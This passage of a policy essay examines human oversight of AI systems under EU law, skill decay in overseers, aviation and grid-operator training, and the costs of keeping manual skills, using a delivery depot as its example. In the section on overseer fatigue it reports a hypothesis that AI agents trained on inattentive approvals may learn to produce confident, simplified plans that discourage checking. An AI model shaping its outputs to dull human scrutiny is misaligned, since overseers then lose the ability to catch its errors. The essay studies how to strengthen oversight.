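All these rules assume that a suitable person appointed by the employer can oversee the software. Ben Green disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that none of these approaches was supported by good evidence, because people generally can't do what the policies require. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and have trouble telling the two apart.

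Green thought such rules could do more harm than good because they make a flawed system look safe, which lets an agency adopt software it would otherwise have had to justify or abandon. Green also thought they shift blame for errors from the people who chose the system to the person who was supposed to catch the errors. Sele and Chugunova found that a human overseer can reassure people without improving decisions, which gives some support to the claim that these rules make flawed systems look safe.

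Green would instead require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that one is suitable for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives could then reject the plan.

Other researchers want to repair oversight rules instead. Sterz, Baum and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), set out four conditions for an effective overseer. The overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough understanding of the system and the situation, control over their own behavior, and intentions that fit the role. A dispatcher who approves everything because she is tired fails the third condition, however much she knows.

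EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, builds on that work to define human oversight as at least one person actively monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. It also lists assumptions that it considers wrong, including that overseers have the authority to decide, that people and machines do better together, and that explanations from the system improve oversight. EDPS agrees with Green about much of what goes wrong, but treats these as problems that better design and organization can reduce.

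It would also be hard for an inspector to tell whether the repairs had worked. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are cheap but may miss ineffective oversight, and experiments, which are more informative but expensive and specific to one workplace. With a checklist, an inspector could confirm that the dispatcher took a course and has a stop button. In an experiment, the inspector would mix some bad routes in with the good ones and count how many the dispatcher caught.

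Green's argument is strongest for overseers who rarely find out whether they were right, such as an official who denies someone a benefit and never hears of them again. A dispatcher often hears about a bad route the same day, so her judgment is more likely to improve. Some overrides also help. Merchants at one spare parts chain raised profits by adjusting the software's forecasts, but the company knew the adjustments helped because researchers had measured them. Green and those who would repair the rules both have good reason to want such measurements, but the AI Act's articles on oversight don't require employers to make them.

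### Competence on the day of appointment

Article 26 requires that overseers "have" the necessary competence. A lawyer could reasonably argue that this duty lasts as long as the overseer does the job, so an employer would break it by leaving oversight to someone who had lost the skill. The Dutch court's focus on the actual decisions also supports this reading.

However, Articles 4, 14 and 26 don't require employers to retest overseers, give them practice at the work or train their successors. Neither do the Platform Work Directive's articles on oversight and review. The evaluation the directive requires every two years covers the effects of the system's decisions, not the overseers' skills. Aviation, by contrast, has rules on practising manual flying.

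Suppose the Act covers the depot's software, and the dispatcher completes an approved course in January 2028. She has 20 years of experience and is clearly competent. For the next three years she approves the software's routes without planning any herself. In 2031 she retires, and the depot replaces her with someone who takes the same course but has never planned a route. The depot has a certificate on file throughout. An inspector who looked only at the file would see no difference between 2028 and 2031, though the depot may have lost most of its ability to run the vans without the software.

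The Finnish accounting firm shows how easily this could happen. It trained a key user, which is roughly what Article 26 requires, and still lost the skill, although the Act wouldn't have covered its software.

Employers also have some room to lower the standard. The Act requires "necessary" competence, and oversight measures only have to be proportionate to the risk and to how independently the system works. A company whose software has made no serious errors in five years might argue that its overseer needs to know less than before. In Gan and Gan's model, organizations cut back on practice for much the same reason.

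Closing the gap might not require a new law. The AI Act already requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 14, and the 2026 regulation extended that requirement to Article 26. The guidelines could explain that overseers must remain competent after they are appointed, and that employers should be able to show this. But they wouldn't be binding, and the Commission must pay particular attention to the needs of small firms when it writes them. Regular practice and a trainee would be much harder for a depot with one dispatcher to afford than for Amazon.

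## What keeps the expertise alive, and what does it cost?

European law requires some employers to appoint competent overseers, but it doesn't require them to keep those people in practice. An employer who wants to do so has to choose a measure that fits how the expertise is being lost. For example, a dispatcher who plans by hand every week keeps her own skill, but her successor learns nothing from it unless he is present.

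| How the knowledge goes | What might keep it | At the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Skills fade without use | Regular practice and drills | The dispatcher plans some mornings without the software |
| Newcomers never learn | Training posts, with manual work first | A trainee plans by hand before using the software |
| People leave | Retention, overlap with a successor, records | She works beside her replacement for three months and notes why she changes routes |
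| Conversations stop | Contact with front-line work | She rides in a van once a month, and drivers still phone her |

Most of the evidence concerns practice, and most of that comes from airlines.

### Flying by hand

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires airlines to train pilots to hand-fly certain maneuvers, including departures, arrivals, stall recovery and flying without reliable airspeed readings. It encourages hand-flying on ordinary flights but does not require it. *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA's advisory guidance, recommends that airlines let pilots hand-fly whole departures and arrivals, and occasionally an entire flight, with different parts of the automation switched off. It recommends that the captain decide when, based on weather, traffic and the state of the crew. The FAA advises against hand-flying quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific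 evidence supports them.

European guidance is voluntary too. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) revised its bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, in June 2025. In *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, the training publisher Halldale describes the bulletin as cautious because EASA wants pilots to assess the risks before they fly by hand.

Encouraging hand-flying may not change much. The FAA urged airlines to promote it in 2013, but the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reports that the FAA couldn't tell how often pilots flew by hand. Of nine airlines the auditors chose at random, only two analyzed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of those two allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers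 said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew.

Grading can also discourage practice. A pilot who conducts official evaluations told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a check, to avoid errors that would count against them. If a depot graded its dispatcher's manual plans, she might use the software for the same reason.

*ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports that a working group sponsored by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency, found many pilots too reliant on automation and weak at basic hand-flying. The group blamed insufficient training and guidance.

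### Does the practice work?

Pilots who land more often seem to fly better by hand. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manually flown instrument approach. ICAO (2024) quotes the finding that first officers on the long-haul A340 generally had more difficulty than those on the A320, which mostly makes shorter trips. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month. But the two groups also fly different aircraft, so lack of practice may not explain the whole difference.

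Pilots who say they regularly fly by hand may still perform below standard. The auditors describe a 2010 test of 30 experienced American airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores on the test maneuvers ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the FAA's standard of 4. The test allowed only basic instruments, so hand-flying with most of the modern displays working may prepare pilots poorly for flying without them.

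The FAA acknowledges another weakness of simulator checks. Pilots know many of the exercises in advance, so a good score may not reflect their skill at anything else. In a 2013 NASA experiment that the auditors summarize, pilots' trained responses didn't carry over well to emergencies that weren't presented the way they usually are in training.

Less predictable drills may help. In a Dutch simulator, twenty airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in an unfamiliar light aircraft. Half knew which failure was coming and practised it repeatedly, while the others faced a mixture of failures without warning. In a surprise test soon afterward, nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the other ten. The groups were small and nobody tested them months later, but the difference is large. A depot drill probably teaches much less if everyone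 knows the bridge will close at 9:40 than if the problem could be a closed bridge, a broken van or a dead phone line.

Some evidence from surgery suggests that skills learned on a simulator last. *Surgery and technical skill decay* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 15 novices to train on a keyhole surgery simulator or to get no training. Five months later, the trained group had become slightly worse on the simulator but had kept its skill when operating on a live pig.

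How often people need to practise depends on the task. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skill at emergency airway care and defibrillation declines four to six months after training, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. This variation supports the FAA's reluctance to set a quota. Nobody has produced comparable figures for dispatching, so any practice schedule for a depot would be a guess that the depot should check with its own tests.

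Even in aviation, the evidence has large gaps. The CAA's *Pilot training review* (2017), a literature review for Britain's aviation regulator, found plenty of research that described pilots' weaknesses and recommended training, but much less on what that training should be. It lists the effectiveness of training courses as one of the things researchers still need to evaluate.

### Rehearsals in power-grid control rooms

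Grid operators' work is more like a dispatcher's. They match the supply of electricity to demand from minute to minute and rearrange the supply when a line or power station fails. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the standards for their training. FERC (2010) approved one that required emergency training for every system operator, and FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) approved its successor.

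The successor, *Operations Personnel Training*, is by NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid. It requires each company to list the real-time tasks on which reliability depends, review the list every year, train its operators in those tasks, and verify that each operator can do every task assigned to them. Companies responsible for the grid's most critical limits, where a violation could set off cascading failures, must also give operators emergency training on a simulator or something similar.

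A depot could copy much of this cheaply. One task on its list might be "replan twelve vans within ten minutes, using only a telephone and a paper map". NERC suggests defining acceptable performance by how quickly, accurately or well someone must do the task, which would let a supervisor observe whether that person is competent.

But the standard has a gap like the one in European law. A company only has to verify once that an operator can do each task, unless the task changes. The standard doesn't require a set number of training hours. Rehearsing an emergency is also different from running the grid without its software.

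The training rule covers staff who dispatch power stations from a central office if they may develop their own instructions, but excludes those who relay instructions without changing them. If software began writing the instructions and the dispatchers only passed them on, then on one reading the company would no longer have to train them, just as they were losing practice. Regulators who write similar rules for AI could avoid this by basing training requirements on what people must do when the system fails.

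### When overseeing wears out the overseer

Drills take people away from the AI for a while, but in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that the hours spent overseeing it are themselves a problem, because "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who approves an AI agent's requests one after another pays less attention to each and loses track of what the agent is doing. She also no longer does the work that taught her to judge the results.

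Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add a danger that Bainbridge's operators did not face. Developers often train AI on people's reactions to it. If a tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to produce confident, simplified plans that discourage checking, which could reduce the overseer's attention further. The three researchers present this loop as a possibility but don't show that it happens.

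Their proposals include points of friction, where the overseer has to think before continuing. She might record her own decision before seeing the agent's, or say what evidence would change her mind. They also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks or between working with and without AI, and regular practice doing the underlying work unaided. Managers could plant known errors in the agent's output and give an overseer who misses them a break or more training.

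Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi don't test any of this themselves, but they cite earlier experiments. Some kinds of friction have reduced people's overreliance on AI advice, though people may dislike using systems that add it. For rotation, they cite a 1996 flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people noticed more failures of an automated system after doing its task by hand for ten minutes.

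| Proposal | At the depot | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | The dispatcher sketches a plan for the closed bridge, then opens the software's | Yes, for reliance on AI advice, but not for keeping a skill over years |
| Rotating between assisted and manual work | She plans Tuesdays by hand | Yes, for noticing failures soon afterward |
| Planting errors | The software puts chilled medicine in a warm van, and a manager cancels the route if she misses it | It measures attention directly, but may not preserve skill |
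| Practising without AI | She plans all twelve routes once a month | Indirectly, with pilots and surgeons |
| Tracking whether she asks for more information when stakes rise | The system counts her calls to drivers before risky decisions | No, this is a new proposal |

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that measures tracking overseers are also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. An overseer who knows that her boss counts her overrides may start overriding good routes.

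One of the three objections they answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but part of their evidence of harm comes from users' own accounts and an early study of brain activity in essay writers, which is weak support for a claim about professional overseers.

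Better tools and explanations may partly solve the problem, but an explanation is useful only to someone alert enough to read it critically. Experiments with a web-browsing agent support this, since a clearer display barely improved people's final judgments.

The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They consider this unproven, and warn that training on the preferences of inattentive people could make AI worse in ways those people don't notice. The objection is stronger for overrides, because a dispatcher who keeps correcting a nearly perfect system will probably do more harm than good. It is weaker for takeovers, because somebody or something else has to plan the routes when the software is down, however good it is.

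### Newcomers, leavers and conversations

The order in which people learn may matter as much as how often they practise. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, Airbus announced in 2014 that pilots training on its new A350 would fly by hand in their first simulator session, before using the automation. A delivery depot could likewise have trainees plan routes by hand for a few months, so that they make the mistakes the software now prevents. If mistakes on real deliveries would be too serious, the trainees could plan simulated ones. This training costs more than it used to, because trainees' work once paid for part of it and the software now does that work for almost nothing.

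The simplest way to keep expertise when planners leave is to have their successors work beside them first. If a firm has 40 planners and six leave each year, a three-month overlap for each adds 18 months of work a year, the equivalent of one and a half planners. The firm could instead spend some of that money on higher pay or part-time work for veterans. Either way, it should start before it announces job cuts, since the people who can most easily find other jobs may leave first.

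Contact with front-line work is probably the cheapest of these measures. The dispatcher could ride in a van once a month and take drivers' calls for an hour each morning, even though the tablet gives the drivers their routes. She would hear about quarrels and blocked loading bays but get no better at planning. No experiment has tested this with dispatchers, but the car-parts merchants talked to suppliers all the time and beat the software on new products, which suggests that such contact could be valuable.

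### Writing down the reasons

A record of reasons would help with departures and could also help an auditor. A dispatcher who changes 15 routes a day and takes 20 seconds to note each reason would spend five minutes a day on the record. A good entry would include a date for checking whether the reason still holds, such as "pharmacist quarreled with this driver, ask again in June". Without the date, the driver could be kept away from the pharmacy for years after the two made up.

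Some knowledge won't fit into such entries. The dispatcher may hear from a driver's voice that he is guessing but be unable to explain how she can tell. If the form requires a reason, she may make up a plausible one, and her successor will learn a rule she never followed. Even an accurate record doesn't give its reader the skill. Someone who has read about every exception at the depot may still need two hours to plan twelve routes.

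Earlier knowledge databases also relied on busy experts to stop work and write entries for strangers, so the entries were often sparse and out of date. AI can read what people have written or said for other reasons, including messages, complaints and transcribed phone calls. The quarrel at the pharmacy might appear in three drivers' messages even though nobody entered it in a database.

AI may also recover knowledge the dispatcher couldn't have explained. Suppose transcripts show that one driver correctly reported 18 of the last 20 road closures and another only nine. Software could use those records to estimate which driver is more likely to be right about the bridge. Some knowledge that seems tacit may therefore be recoverable if enough related evidence is recorded. Block is trying to do this for a whole company with its company world model.

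The method still depends on people talking. Drivers may be less frank if they know software is transcribing their calls, and they say some things only in the loading yard. If they stop phoning, there will be nothing to transcribe. The depot also needs a copy of the records outside the main system, for when that system is down.

### Forty planners, one day a month

The following example shows how a firm could weigh the cost of practice. The figures for pay and losses are invented.

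If a firm's 40 planners each work 20 days a month and plan by hand on one of those days, the firm gives up 5% of their working time, equal to two full-time planners. At $60,000 a year per planner, that costs $120,000 a year. The firm can stagger the days so that two people plan by hand each day, and compare their plans with the software's.

Let $p$ be the chance each year that the software fails and people must take over, $S$ the loss that practised planners would prevent in one such failure, and $C$ the yearly cost of practice. Practice pays for itself on average if

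$$p\,S>C$$

| Chance of a failure in a year | Loss that practice must prevent per failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | $240,000 |
| 10% | $1.2 million |
| 2% | $6 million |
| 0.5% | $24 million |

$S$ is less than the full cost of a failure, because practised planners can't prevent all of it. If a failure costs $2 million and practised planners would halve that cost, $S$ is $1 million, and practice is worthwhile if the yearly chance of failure is above 12%. The calculation treats the practice days as a pure loss. The true cost is lower if planners find software faults on those days, and higher if the firm uses their worse routes. The calculation also assumes that one day a month is enough to keep the skill, which nobody has tested.

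A firm that judges managers on quarterly results may cancel the practice even when it is worthwhile. With a 10% yearly chance of failure, about 97% of quarters pass without one, and in those quarters the practice appears in the accounts only as a $30,000 expense. Cancelling it saves money immediately, while the planners' skills take months or years to fade. A manager who cancels it and leaves the job after three years has a 73% chance of never seeing a failure.

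The firm may also bear only part of the loss. Suppose practice would prevent $1.2 million of harm per failure, of which $400,000 would fall on the firm and the rest on its customers. The practice would break even at a 10% yearly chance of failure if everyone's losses are counted, but at 30% if only the firm's are. A hospital that depends on the deliveries could close some of this gap by making regular drills a condition of its contract.

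### What can be allowed to lapse

Keeping every old skill would be wasteful, because some of what veterans would preserve is only habit. Practice also takes time from work that people still do better than machines.

A reasonable test is whether the organization could recover the skill, or find a substitute, before its absence did serious harm.

| Skill | Time before serious harm | Possible substitute | Keep it? |
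|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing where every warehouse item is | Hours | A second copy of the records | No |
| Finding the shortest route among 120 stops | Hours | A rougher route | No |
| Fixed-asset accounting | Months | Consultants | Perhaps not, but someone must know what the software does |
| Replanning twelve vans when the software is down | About ten minutes | A second system with its own map and network | Yes, unless the depot has one |
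| Dispatching ambulances | Minutes | A neighboring service, if it has spare capacity | Yes |

The accounting firm in Finland passes part of this test, since its errors didn't need fixing immediately. Its mistake was to forget that one of the steps existed, so nobody knew to call the consultants. An organization can let people forget how to do a task and still make sure that someone knows the task exists, what a wrong result looks like and whom to call.

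But skills are sometimes hard to separate. Drawing ordinary routes by hand may be how a dispatcher learns which delays spread, so if she stops drawing them, she may eventually lose that knowledge too. The pilots Casner and colleagues tested did worse at navigating than at steering, which suggests spending more practice time on disruptions and decisions than on routine plans.

A company has to apply the test while people with the skill still work there and can explain what it involves.
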